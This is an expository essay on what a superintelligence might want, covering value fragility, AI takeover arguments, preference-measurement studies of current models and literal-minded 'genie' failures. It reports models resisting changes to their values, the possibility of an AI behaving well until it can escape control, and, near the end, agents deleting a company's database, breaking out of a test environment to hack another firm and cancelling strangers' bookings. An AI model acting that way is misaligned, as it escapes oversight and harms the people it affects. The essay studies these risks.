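One way to predict what a superintelligence will do is to look at its designers. If they can give it a stable goal, we can predict even before they build it that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is.

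Another way is to look at what the machine inherits. In Bostrom's example, a machine copied from a human brain would inherit that person's motives. He warns that these could easily become corrupted when the brain is copied, when the copy is later enhanced to superintelligence, or during ordinary operation.

Neither method fits a language model exactly, but both are still somewhat useful. The behavior developers reward is evidence of what a model will do, though weaker evidence than a goal written into a program would be. Learning from human writing is also a kind of inheritance, though it can be corrupted in more ways than Bostrom's copied brain.

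The third method works regardless of how the machine was built. Some things, such as staying in operation and keeping one's present goals, are useful for almost any final goal, so we can expect intelligent agents with very different goals to seek them. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The method becomes more useful as machines become more intelligent, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

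However, the thesis covers a wide range of goals rather than all of them, and Bostrom's argument about survival assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. A machine that only wanted to finish a crossword in the next five minutes would have little reason to acquire money or military power. To predict whether a machine will seek power, we need to know roughly how far into the future its goals extend and whether they can ever be fully satisfied, but not exactly what they are.

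Ignorance of a machine's values should not reassure anyone. If a machine has an unknown goal that is long-term and never fully satisfied, the main thing we can predict is that it will have reasons to gather resources and resist interference. If only a narrow range of values would be safe in a superintelligence, people who want to build one need a good reason to think its values will fall within that range, and the claim that nobody can tell does not provide one.

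The reply works only if the range of machine values that people could live well with is narrow. If it were wide, not knowing which of those values a machine had would matter much less.

### Fragile values

The best-known argument that the range is narrow comes from Yudkowsky, who claimed in 2009 that human value is fragile. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes his claim that there is more than one way for "a single blow" to shatter all value. Yudkowsky imagined that a superintelligence with every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If it lacked only the wish for contact with reality, it might put everyone into machines that simulate a good life. If it valued everything humans do except consciousness, it might create a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

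The reason this might happen has to do with how hard the machine searches. Suppose that U is how good a possible future really is by human standards, V is the score the machine gives it, and E is the machine's error:

V = U + E

If the error never exceeds some small amount e in either direction, the future with the highest V will be at most 2e worse than the best future available. The machine's slightly wrong values will then do little damage, however hard it searches.

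But the error might be small only in familiar cases. Say that among futures much like the present, U runs from 0 to 10 and E is never more than 1. A machine that chooses from these will choose well. Now let it choose from every possible future, where U runs from 0 to 100 but E can reach a million. The future with the highest score will have an enormous error, so we will learn almost nothing about U from its score. We should expect that future to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter contains nothing that people care about. People in the field call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

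Carlsmith thinks this is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility, but that it is far from airtight. Its defenders need to say much more about when and why a slightly wrong score stops matching the right one. He also mentions Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are special kinds of small difference. Removing boredom or consciousness altogether takes only one item off a list of values but would change a life greatly. A machine that cared about boredom only a little less than we do might produce a somewhat more repetitive future.

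Carlsmith's main worry is that Yudkowsky's argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy for everyone to live in experience machines, or to repeat the best experiences forever. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a future that they controlled would be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track through the middle of the system, so for short journeys it doesn't matter which train you take, but later they separate, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Similarly, stealing from the poor is wrong under most moral systems, but they differ greatly on what someone with unlimited power should do. For example, a person who wants as much happiness as possible may have much the same outlook as one who mainly wants to prevent suffering, except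 that the second might choose an empty universe.

If small differences in values are enough to justify fear, each of us should fear everyone else, and even our own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change our values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would do far better than paperclips. It seems right to reply that AIs may differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another. But then the argument depends on how large the difference is, and showing that a machine's values are not exactly ours isn't enough.

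In an appendix to his later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives further examples of values that do not seem fragile. Many different futures would satisfy someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering. A machine that cared somewhat about how things went by other people's standards would also leave room for values it had failed to learn, though this concern may itself be hard to get right.

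Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the idea. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the 2025 book does not emphasize it because he doubts that present methods will get close enough for a near miss. He expects an AI that has learned some of our values roughly right for its training but would most prefer to satisfy them in entirely different ways, rather than one that loves everything we love except music.

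### Strange motives and catastrophic ones

Carlsmith's essay is mainly a reply to that book. As he reconstructs it, the book's argument is that an AI with strange drives will most want a world that people would find worthless, and that a superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create that world.

He concedes that if an AI has long-term goals of its own that are not exactly right, and pursues them hard enough, the result will be roughly worthless to us. But he disputes that developers have to build an AI like that.

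An AI with strange drives will do something odd in some situations, but it will cause a catastrophe only if it also tries to seize power in situations where it could succeed. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to connect the two. They often seem content to show that an AI's motives won't carry over perfectly to every new case, when the question is whether those motives will carry over well enough to the cases that matter.

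He compares this with recognising cats. Image-recognition systems make some mistakes that no human would make, especially on pictures altered to fool them, so they evidently do not see cats as we do. They still classify most new photographs correctly. Carlsmith suspects that choosing, from a set of possible actions, one that fits a common-sense reading of instructions is not so different from choosing a picture with a cat in it. An AI could have a strange idea of what its instructions meant and still choose acceptably nearly every time.

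Finding the most cat-like picture possible is a different task from recognising a cat. A system that searches every possible picture for the one with the highest cat score may pick one that doesn't look like a cat, because the search will find pictures that the system wrongly scores highly. Carlsmith thinks an unchecked ruler is in this position. It chooses the one it likes best from all possible futures, so its values have to be extremely exact. A corrigible AI that follows instructions only has to recognise that certain actions are forbidden and reject them.

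The way people treat honesty illustrates this. An honest person usually rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing to say. They would also refuse to lie today even if telling the truth would lead them to tell five lies tomorrow, because their rule applies to the present act and not to the total number of lies. Two honest people can disagree about what honesty requires in some far-fetched cases and still both be trustworthy in an unusual real one. Carlsmith thinks an AI could likewise be safe if it cared about "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty, provided that the two matched wherever a lie would be dangerous.

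Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mature AI would want power anyway, because at least one of its many complicated preferences is likely to be open-ended. It could always satisfy such a preference a little more by using more matter and energy. If an AI had 50 independent preferences, each with a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

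Carlsmith replies that the book does not show that an AI would have so many separate drives, and that one open-ended drive wouldn't by itself decide what the AI did. The AI might already be fairly content, object strongly to the methods it would need, or fear what would happen if it failed. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares overlook these possibilities because they imagine a machine so dominant that it could take over with almost no effort or risk, so even the faintest wish for more would be enough to make it do so. Weaker AIs will come first, and he thinks developers can limit their opportunities to seize power, so that their other motives will affect what they do.

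Much of the disagreement is therefore about how powerful the AI is when people first have to rely on its motives. Carlsmith's comparison with cats also becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more powerful, because an AI working hard towards some outcome will search for plans that get past its own rules, while a photograph does not try to get itself classified as a cat. An AI with a rule against lying, for example, may find a way to take control without telling a lie. Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious problems for his approach. Another is how strong to make the rules, since an AI will override a weak rule when enough is at stake, and a rule with unlimited weight could make it so cautious about lying that it never gets anything done. The imaginary hospital system shows what a search for ways around the rules might look like. It did not try to take over, but it found a plan that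 satisfied the lawsuit model and defeated the purpose of a hospital.

The comparison also leaves out deception. A cat classifier has no reason to do well in tests and then change its behaviour, but an AI with a long-term goal might. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a machine that only wanted rewards would behave well as long as it could not escape control. We could therefore learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it could escape. Carlsmith accepts that scheming is a separate danger and says he is very worried about it.

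He still calls relying on the strange motives of AIs smarter than humans "extremely dangerous", although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. He wants developers to use AIs of intermediate ability to find a better way to build more powerful ones, so that nobody has to depend on a superintelligence whose motives they do not understand.

### A trillionth of kindness

A superintelligence with strange values might spare people even after taking over, if it cared about them slightly. Soares and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*.

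Soares does not object to strangeness in itself. If the future were full of artificial minds having fun in ways he could not understand, he would count that as a win. But he expects a future without any fun. In his illustrative story, an AI fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that satisfy some drive left over from its training, and nobody is there to watch them, since the AI itself feels nothing.

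Christiano agrees that good values don't arise automatically, but he does not think an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them just to use their atoms. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them in return. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on giving such creatures what they want. Soares and Yudkowsky seem confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which would make it a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

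Such tiny fractions matter because a superintelligence might have such vast resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that wanted to collect all of that light could leave us our share by giving up only that fraction. Christiano thinks that with kindness at the level of a billionth, people would not have to die.

He also argues that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. The argument that at least one of its preferences will be open-ended has the same form. If having many drives makes an AI likely to want more and more matter, it may also make the AI likely to want to leave us some. Neither argument establishes how likely any single drive is to be kind or open-ended, so the problem of measure arises again for both.

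Soares answers that there are many ways of caring about what weaker creatures want, and that most of them would not help us. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up. He also doubts that humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend the money turning them into creatures that understood friendship. Another commenter hated factory farming and would spend much of his own money to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens.

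Christiano replies that ordinary kindness is less complicated than this. Most people who tried to help a weaker species would ask it what it wanted, find out that it did not want to be killed or transformed, and do something else. If they were afraid of doing harm, they could leave it alone. This seems true of most people, and it makes the target larger than Soares suggests. It is harder to say whether an AI's concern would take the same form. A third participant expected that such concern would not survive long reflection, and that an AI that liked human-like things would come to prefer some improved version of humans to the people who happened to exist.

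An AI that is slightly kind might also be slightly cruel. One commenter asked why a machine that was one trillionth kind could not also be one trillionth inclined to enjoy its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways they would hate, and denied only that it would be completely indifferent to them.

The exchange made Soares slightly more open to the idea that an AI would keep people around and change them to suit itself, and he gave this a chance of at least one in a thousand. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, which he considers nearly as alarming as a 95% chance. They disagree about the chance of survival, but neither thinks the hope that a machine will be kind is a reason to let it take over.

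### Preferences that cost little to satisfy

If an AI's preferences are strange but modest, developers may be able to give it what it wants before it has any reason to fight for it. Under a 2026 proposal, developers would satisfy unintended preferences that take few resources to meet, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously and it stays useful. The most likely example is an AI that wants high scores. Developers could guarantee it a nearly perfect score for every task on which it cooperated, with a small bonus for good work.

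The idea is to treat such a preference like hunger. Evolution gave people hunger for reasons that have nothing to do with morality, and a hungry person may lie or steal. But food is cheap, so societies mostly avoid the problem by making sure people can eat without stealing. The same approach applies to any preference that a modest payment can satisfy, even if the preference is neither human nor admirable.

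Suppose an AI cares only about its score, which ranges from 0 to 1. It normally gets 0.3, and it thinks that if it seized control it could give itself 1. If a failed attempt would leave it with 0, it has a reason to try whenever its chance of success is above 30%. Now suppose developers promise it 0.99 for cooperating, and it is 95% sure they will keep their word. Cooperation is then worth about 0.94 to it, so it should not try to seize control unless it is at least 94% sure of succeeding.

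This proposal works only if the AI's other preferences are harmless. If nine tenths of its unintended motivation were a wish for high scores and the rest a wish for power, satisfying the wish for scores might leave it free to concentrate on power. Satisfied AIs might also become lazy. An AI that was almost certain it could take over would have little reason to settle for a promise, so the proposal's author does not expect the approach to work for machines far more powerful than humanity.

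Developers would also have to find out what an AI wants, which the author considers the biggest obstacle. An AI may not believe that developers will pay, since they control nearly everything it sees, or it may expect them to disapprove of what it tells them. The author showed Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of the proposal and then tried the method on it. It generally denied having any preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus another $5 if it completed the task, and the author made the donation. According to a summary of its reasoning, it denied being "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". It may have had no such preference, or it may have thought that admitting to one would be unwelcome.

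## What present AI systems turn out to like

Claude's denials are weak evidence either way, because training also affects how a model talks about itself. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure a model's preferences that rely less on asking it directly.

### How to measure a liking

The most common method is the forced choice. Researchers describe two outcomes and tell the model to name the one it prefers. They repeat this with many pairs, in both orders, and then look for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave each outcome x an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), because a model doesn't always choose the same way. The probability that it picks x over y is then

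P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ uses the bell-shaped normal curve to turn the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average score, the probability is 1/2. If x scores one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, it is about 92%.

No set of scores can fit circular choices, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. A good fit therefore suggests that the choices are coherent. It does not show that the model cares about the outcomes, since a person can rank paint colours consistently without wanting to paint anything.

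Researchers can also ask a model to rate an experience, for example from 1 to 7, or give it a way to end a conversation and see when it does. Ending a conversation is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating. But a model might end an abusive conversation because it has learned that assistants should, whether or not it dislikes the abuse.

### Coherent choices and unequal lives

Mazeika and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested 23 models' preferences among 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Larger models were more decisive and more coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Random choices would produce them in a quarter of sets.

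The scores also predicted some of what models did when they could answer freely. For instance, when asked which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time. The researchers could estimate the scores from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models.

The most surprising preferences concerned whose lives matter. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's life. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

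These ratios need some care, because nobody asked GPT-4o how many Americans are worth one Japanese person. The researchers had it compare outcomes involving different numbers of each, and fitted a curve to the scores:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for each nationality. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Because the score rises so slowly with the number of lives, a fairly small difference in score between two nationalities becomes a large difference in lives. So we can't conclude from the ratio that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. The ranking of nationalities is still worrying, since GPT-4o's developers probably didn't want it to have one.

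Some of the models' other preferences were closer to human ones. When choosing between $1,000 now and more money later, larger models discounted future rewards roughly as people do, with the value falling quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grew. Larger models also tended to give lower scores to outcomes that gave an AI power through force.

The models were less willing to have their values changed, however. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models gave lower scores to reversals of their stronger preferences. We would expect this from the argument about Gandhi and the pill, although the researchers point out that giving such a future a low score is different from resisting it. When they retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, its agreement with the assembly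 rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not been trained on.

### The study of 56 models

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) extended the method from states of the world to conversations. It studies "functional wellbeing", meaning how far a model behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad, and takes no position on whether models feel anything.

The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the procedure in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). The researchers generated conversations of many kinds and put pairs of them into a model's context as though it had taken part in both. They then asked the model which had made it "more happy / less sad". Separately, they asked it to rate each conversation from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the ratings and the choices was 0.47, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. The two measures agreed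 more closely in larger models.

The researchers also located a zero point on the scale, to separate conversations that a model would rather have from those it would rather avoid. Scores on this scale were related to how often models used a stop button when they had one. The Center for AI Safety published these scores for common kinds of conversation, among others:

| Kind of conversation | Score |
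|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Providing therapy | +0.75 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Formatting data | +0.50 |
| Playing the user's girlfriend or boyfriend | −0.29 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| Writing low-quality text to attract search engines | −1.17 |
| Talking to a user in crisis | −1.34 |
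| Facing a jailbreak attempt | −1.63 |

Most of this list resembles what office workers might say they like. Models also scored conversations higher when users thanked them. The bottom of the list is odder. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, scored worse than conversations with people in serious trouble. According to the Center for AI Safety, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a jailbreak attempt significantly worse than learning that a user was being physically abused. A kind person would presumably mind the abuse more. Models may rate jailbreaks so low because developers train them heavily to resist them.

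The study also ranked models by how many of 500 realistic conversations they did not clearly score as negative. Among the largest models, Grok 4.2 came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last. In every family, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, told Fortune that larger models may notice rudeness more and find dull tasks more boring (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*).

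Williams objects that tests like these do not separate a pleasant or unpleasant state from a preference, a value judgement or role-play. A model could rate a conversation about fraud as unhappy because fraud is wrong, or because that is what a helpful assistant would say. Whether the model feels anything matters less for the question of what a superintelligence would want, but the objection does mean that the scores mix different things. The low score for tedious work looks like a taste, while the low score for fraud looks more like a value, and a model could keep one and lose the other.

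### Sunlight, bread and noise

The researchers then searched for inputs that models would like as much as possible, which they called euphorics. To find texts, they used reinforcement learning and rewarded whatever a model preferred in forced choices. The text for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model with public weights, lists small pleasures, including sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, just-baked bread, soft grass under bare feet, good friends and a cup of tea.

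Although Qwen has no feet and has never eaten bread, the human-values view can explain its choice simply. On that view, people often write about contentment in this way, and the model picked up the liking along with the language. Someone who took the story of Mink literally might have expected a string of nonsense words instead. The result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the researchers were looking for text that people could interpret, which was always likely to describe recognisable pleasures.

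The strength of the preference is less human. The Center for AI Safety reports that models preferred such inputs, which might describe only a cosy afternoon, to curing cancer. In contrived settings, they also chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. But this may be a case of extremal Goodhart, since a long search selected these texts for their high scores. If so, these choices are a poor guide to what models prefer in ordinary conversations, and better evidence of what can happen when something optimises a model's preferences as hard as it can.

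To make the images, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted the pixels thousands of times, each time to make the model like the image more. The finished images still look like noise to people, but they had large effects on the models. Although the researchers had optimised them only for the models' choices, the images also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness, made their writing more cheerful and made them less likely to press stop. The models did as well as before on standard tests of ability.

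When the models could choose repeatedly between several options, one of which delivered a euphoric input, they came to choose that option most of the time. They also became more willing to do things they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them more of these inputs. The same method can produce inputs that models dislike as much as possible. After seeing such images, one model described the future in one word, "grim". Because nobody knows whether models can suffer, the researchers advise against scaling up this part of the work.

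Nobody would have guessed that a model's favourite picture looks like static, just as nobody studying early humans would have guessed that people would like sucralose. But when asked what was in the pleasing images, the models described kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies. In the unpleasant ones they reported distorted faces, blood and crawling ants. The noise is therefore weaker evidence for strange values than it first appears, because the models seem to like the kind of picture that many people like, even though they find it in images that look like static to people.

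This is much like Carlsmith's example of searching for the most cat-like picture possible. Defenders of the human-values view could say that the problem is the model's perception, and that a superintelligence would see that the noise contains no kittens.

That may be true, but the superintelligence might go on liking the noise, as people go on enjoying sweeteners. The experiment can't settle whether it would, because the models don't seem to have recognised the noise as noise. It does show that the object that best satisfies a familiar taste can contain nothing people value, which is roughly the worry Yudkowsky and Soares have about a superintelligence free to choose from every possible object.

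### The goblins

The sources of most of these likings are guesswork, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a much smaller one developed during training.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more than before and "gremlin" 52% more. With GPT-5.4, the creatures came up even more often, mostly in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy included an instruction to be playful with language. Its responses made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest.

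OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins. The reward was meant for playfulness, and nobody had intended it to favor metaphors with creatures.

That explains the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the ones elsewhere. During training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them, although only the Nerdy answers earned the reward. OpenAI says this is partly because reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded. Developers also used some of the model's own answers as examples for later fine-tuning. Those answers contained more goblins than before, so the next round of training strengthened the habit. The examples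 for GPT-5.5 also contained too many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the same fondness for goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex, its programming tool, to curb mentions of them.

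This is a clear real case of several things Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The developers rewarded one thing and also strengthened a habit that went along with it, and the habit spread to situations where it was not rewarded. It did not lower any test score. The developers could correct it once they understood it, but too late for the next model.

A verbal habit is much weaker evidence than a goal would be. Someone who wants a thing will usually look for another way to get it when the first way fails, and will give up something else for it. The neighbour who loves carpentry would find more wood if hers ran out. OpenAI describes a model that used certain words too often, but not one that steered conversations towards goblins, resisted losing them or did worse work in order to mention them. Such a habit doesn't require any picture of the future, so making the model more intelligent would not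 by itself turn the habit into a plan. The habit is also fairly human, since people joke by comparing things to goblins too.

### Rewording, context and indifference

A preference that disappears when someone rephrases the question would be little evidence of what a superintelligence would want. To test whether the preferences of GPT-4o and its smaller version were stable, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and placed the questions after long records of programming work. The models ranked the outcomes in much the same way each time.

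Other researchers have changed more than the wording, and their results are less reassuring. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test that also let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When the models stated their preferences, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral in this way, depending on the model. A forced choice would have made all of these answers look like preferences.

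Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was unsure which of two outcomes it preferred, it tended to pick whichever was listed as option A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. They partly correct for this by asking each question in both orders, so that these choices split evenly and correctly record indifference. This works less well for a model that would have said "it depends", because it may pick the same outcome in both orders and still have no general preference for it.

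Context seems to matter more than wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested how changing the deployment setting affected models' judgments of countries on various traits. Changing the setting significantly affected 75.6% of country-trait combinations, compared with 34.4% for paraphrasing, and moved countries about three times as far in the rankings. This is compatible with the test with programming records, because those records were irrelevant to the questions, while a deployment setting may suggest what sort of answer is suitable.

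In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they liked with the conversation topics they chose and how they moved around a virtual environment. Stated preferences and behaviour often matched, but more closely in some models than in others, and small disturbances changed the responses. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found significant limitations in surveys of models' cultural values, and warned that researchers often skip the checks that would show whether a result comes from the model or from the test's design.

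People are inconsistent too, and we still say they have preferences. Models may be inconsistent because they can play many characters who like different things. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of two models that predicts which tasks they will choose. When the researchers gave a model an evil persona, both its preferences and the activity along this direction changed. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, pushing the activity along the direction changed the choices of every persona they tried. The personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanism that produces preferences, even though their preferences differ. If so, asking what a model likes may not make much sense without specifying the character.

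### Whether models act on what they like

A model can say it prefers one outcome to another without having to act on that preference, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as sorting 20 words alphabetically or 40. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, like writing crossword clues. More capable models showed a larger difference. *Social Priors* (2026) calls dislike of tedium the largest preference known in this field.

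In another experiment, the researchers let models write whatever they wanted, then wrote questions that would lead to similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every other kind, all of which came from real people. The models avoided obscene questions and, more worryingly, questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. When they had to choose between professional tasks, they ranked scientific and technical work highest and real estate lowest.

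Wang, Lobanova and colleagues consider many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training aims do not easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, and have no obvious reason to train them to dislike real estate. The preference for leisure may simply reflect the kind of text a model is already likely to produce. A model that tends to write about certain subjects when given no task might pick a question about them for that reason.

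Developers have begun to report similar tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include choices that the models had to act on. But they cover only five features of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Testing only features chosen in advance would probably miss a dislike of real estate, let alone a taste that no one had imagined.

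A preference between tasks could still be very different from a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, and could predict new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and said that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. Sometimes the outcome was one the model had ranked high, and sometimes it was one the model had ranked low.

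A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models being tested could have done better, because when the researchers stressed the importance of the competition and of doing well, the panel preferred that work 76.8% of the time. The tested models also took account of what the money was for, since their work got worse when it would go to something harmful.

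This is the best evidence so far that a model can have a coherent ranking without treating it as a goal. One test that *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes for a welfare-like state is whether it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The rankings in this experiment would fail a similar test. But they might fail only because developers train models to do good work whoever benefits, so that preferences affect which tasks models choose but not how hard they try. In the experiments with euphoric inputs, the promise of another such input also made models do things they would otherwise refuse, which suggests that preferences can motivate them. Perhaps only unusually strong preferences motivate present models, or perhaps those inputs disturb them in some other way.

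### What the four views make of the findings

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences. Convergence, the idea that intelligence leads minds to the same values, would explain this, but the researchers think the likely reason is that the models learn from much of the same text. Telling the two explanations apart would require training capable models on very different material. The models' political views also cluster on the left by American standards, and few people who believe in convergence would want to argue that intelligence itself leads to those views.

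Models' everyday likings fit the human-values view well. Models prefer creative work to drudgery, respond to thanks and describe pleasing images in terms of kittens and babies, all of which people could have predicted from human writing. Soares would answer that we should expect even an AI with the wrong drives to look normal in familiar situations. By that standard, the optimised inputs are more informative, because they are far outside the models' training. The results were mixed, with a text that most people would enjoy and images in which they would see nothing.

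The evidence on context and effort supports the view that we cannot tell what a superintelligence would want. If a model's preferences depend on its setting and persona, and it will not work harder to satisfy most of them, they are a poor basis for predicting what a much more powerful system would do with the world.

As models get larger, they steadily become more coherent, dislike tedium more and are less willing to have their values changed. If these trends continue, a superintelligence would have firmer preferences than present models do, but the trends are little help in predicting what it would prefer. Present models also choose mostly from options written by researchers, whereas a superintelligence could invent its own. Researchers can more easily track whether the gap between ranking an outcome and working for it closes, by repeating Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with each new generation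 of models.

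## Wishes granted to the letter

A machine with no tastes or goals of its own, which only carried out requests, could still do harm because the people making the requests could leave something out. Storytellers described this problem long before computers existed.

### What goes wrong in the stories

King Midas asked the god Dionysus to make everything he touched turn to gold. He made no exception for his food or his daughter, so they turned to gold too. Tithonus's lover asked for him to live for ever but forgot to ask that he also stay young, so he withered but could not die.

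The mathematician Norbert Wiener retold two more recent stories in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy has to fill a water butt while his master is out. He uses the part of a spell he remembers to make a broom fetch the water. The broom works quickly and well, but when the butt overflows, the boy cannot remember the words that stop it. He has nearly drowned by the time the sorcerer returns.

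"The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, is about a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. An elderly couple wish for £200. Soon afterwards, their son dies in an accident at the factory where he works, and the company offers them £200. They wish for their son back, hear a knock at the door in the dark, and use the last wish to send the ghost away. The couple had assumed that the money would come by acceptable means, but they had not said so.

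Wiener thought the danger in all these tales was that magic is literal-minded and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". It can do harm without any ill will, as the broom does to the apprentice. Wiener also discusses the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie from a jar, but that genie has already decided to kill whoever frees him, so careful wording would not help. In a third kind of case, a genie grants a wish exactly as the wisher meant it and the wisher still regrets it.

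### Wiener's warning and the King Midas problem

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, applied the same idea to machines. He rejected the common belief that machines would always stay under human control because nothing could come out of them that nobody had put in. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who wrote them. He also thought that machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because they were faster. By the time someone understood what a machine was doing and objected, it might have finished.

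One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner by making a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

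In his later book, Wiener explained why this is harder than it sounds. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if something looks wrong, so they don't have to foresee everything at the start. They can't do that with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He also thought that people's vague and incomplete aims had done little harm because they lacked the power to pursue them very far.

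The computer scientist Stuart Russell, author of *Human Compatible* (2019), calls this the King Midas problem. People give a machine an objective that is not quite what they want, and the machine is good at achieving it. When the objective is wrong, a more capable machine may produce a worse result.

### AI agents as genies

Raghavan and Schneier (2026) argue in *AIs as Modern Genies* that people are now in this position with AI agents, language models that can use software, spend money and send messages with little supervision. They describe three incidents from 2026. In April, an agent trying to fix a problem it hit during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test got out of its closed test environment and broke into another company. In August, people learned that an agent had got its user into a full gym class by cancelling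 other people's reservations.

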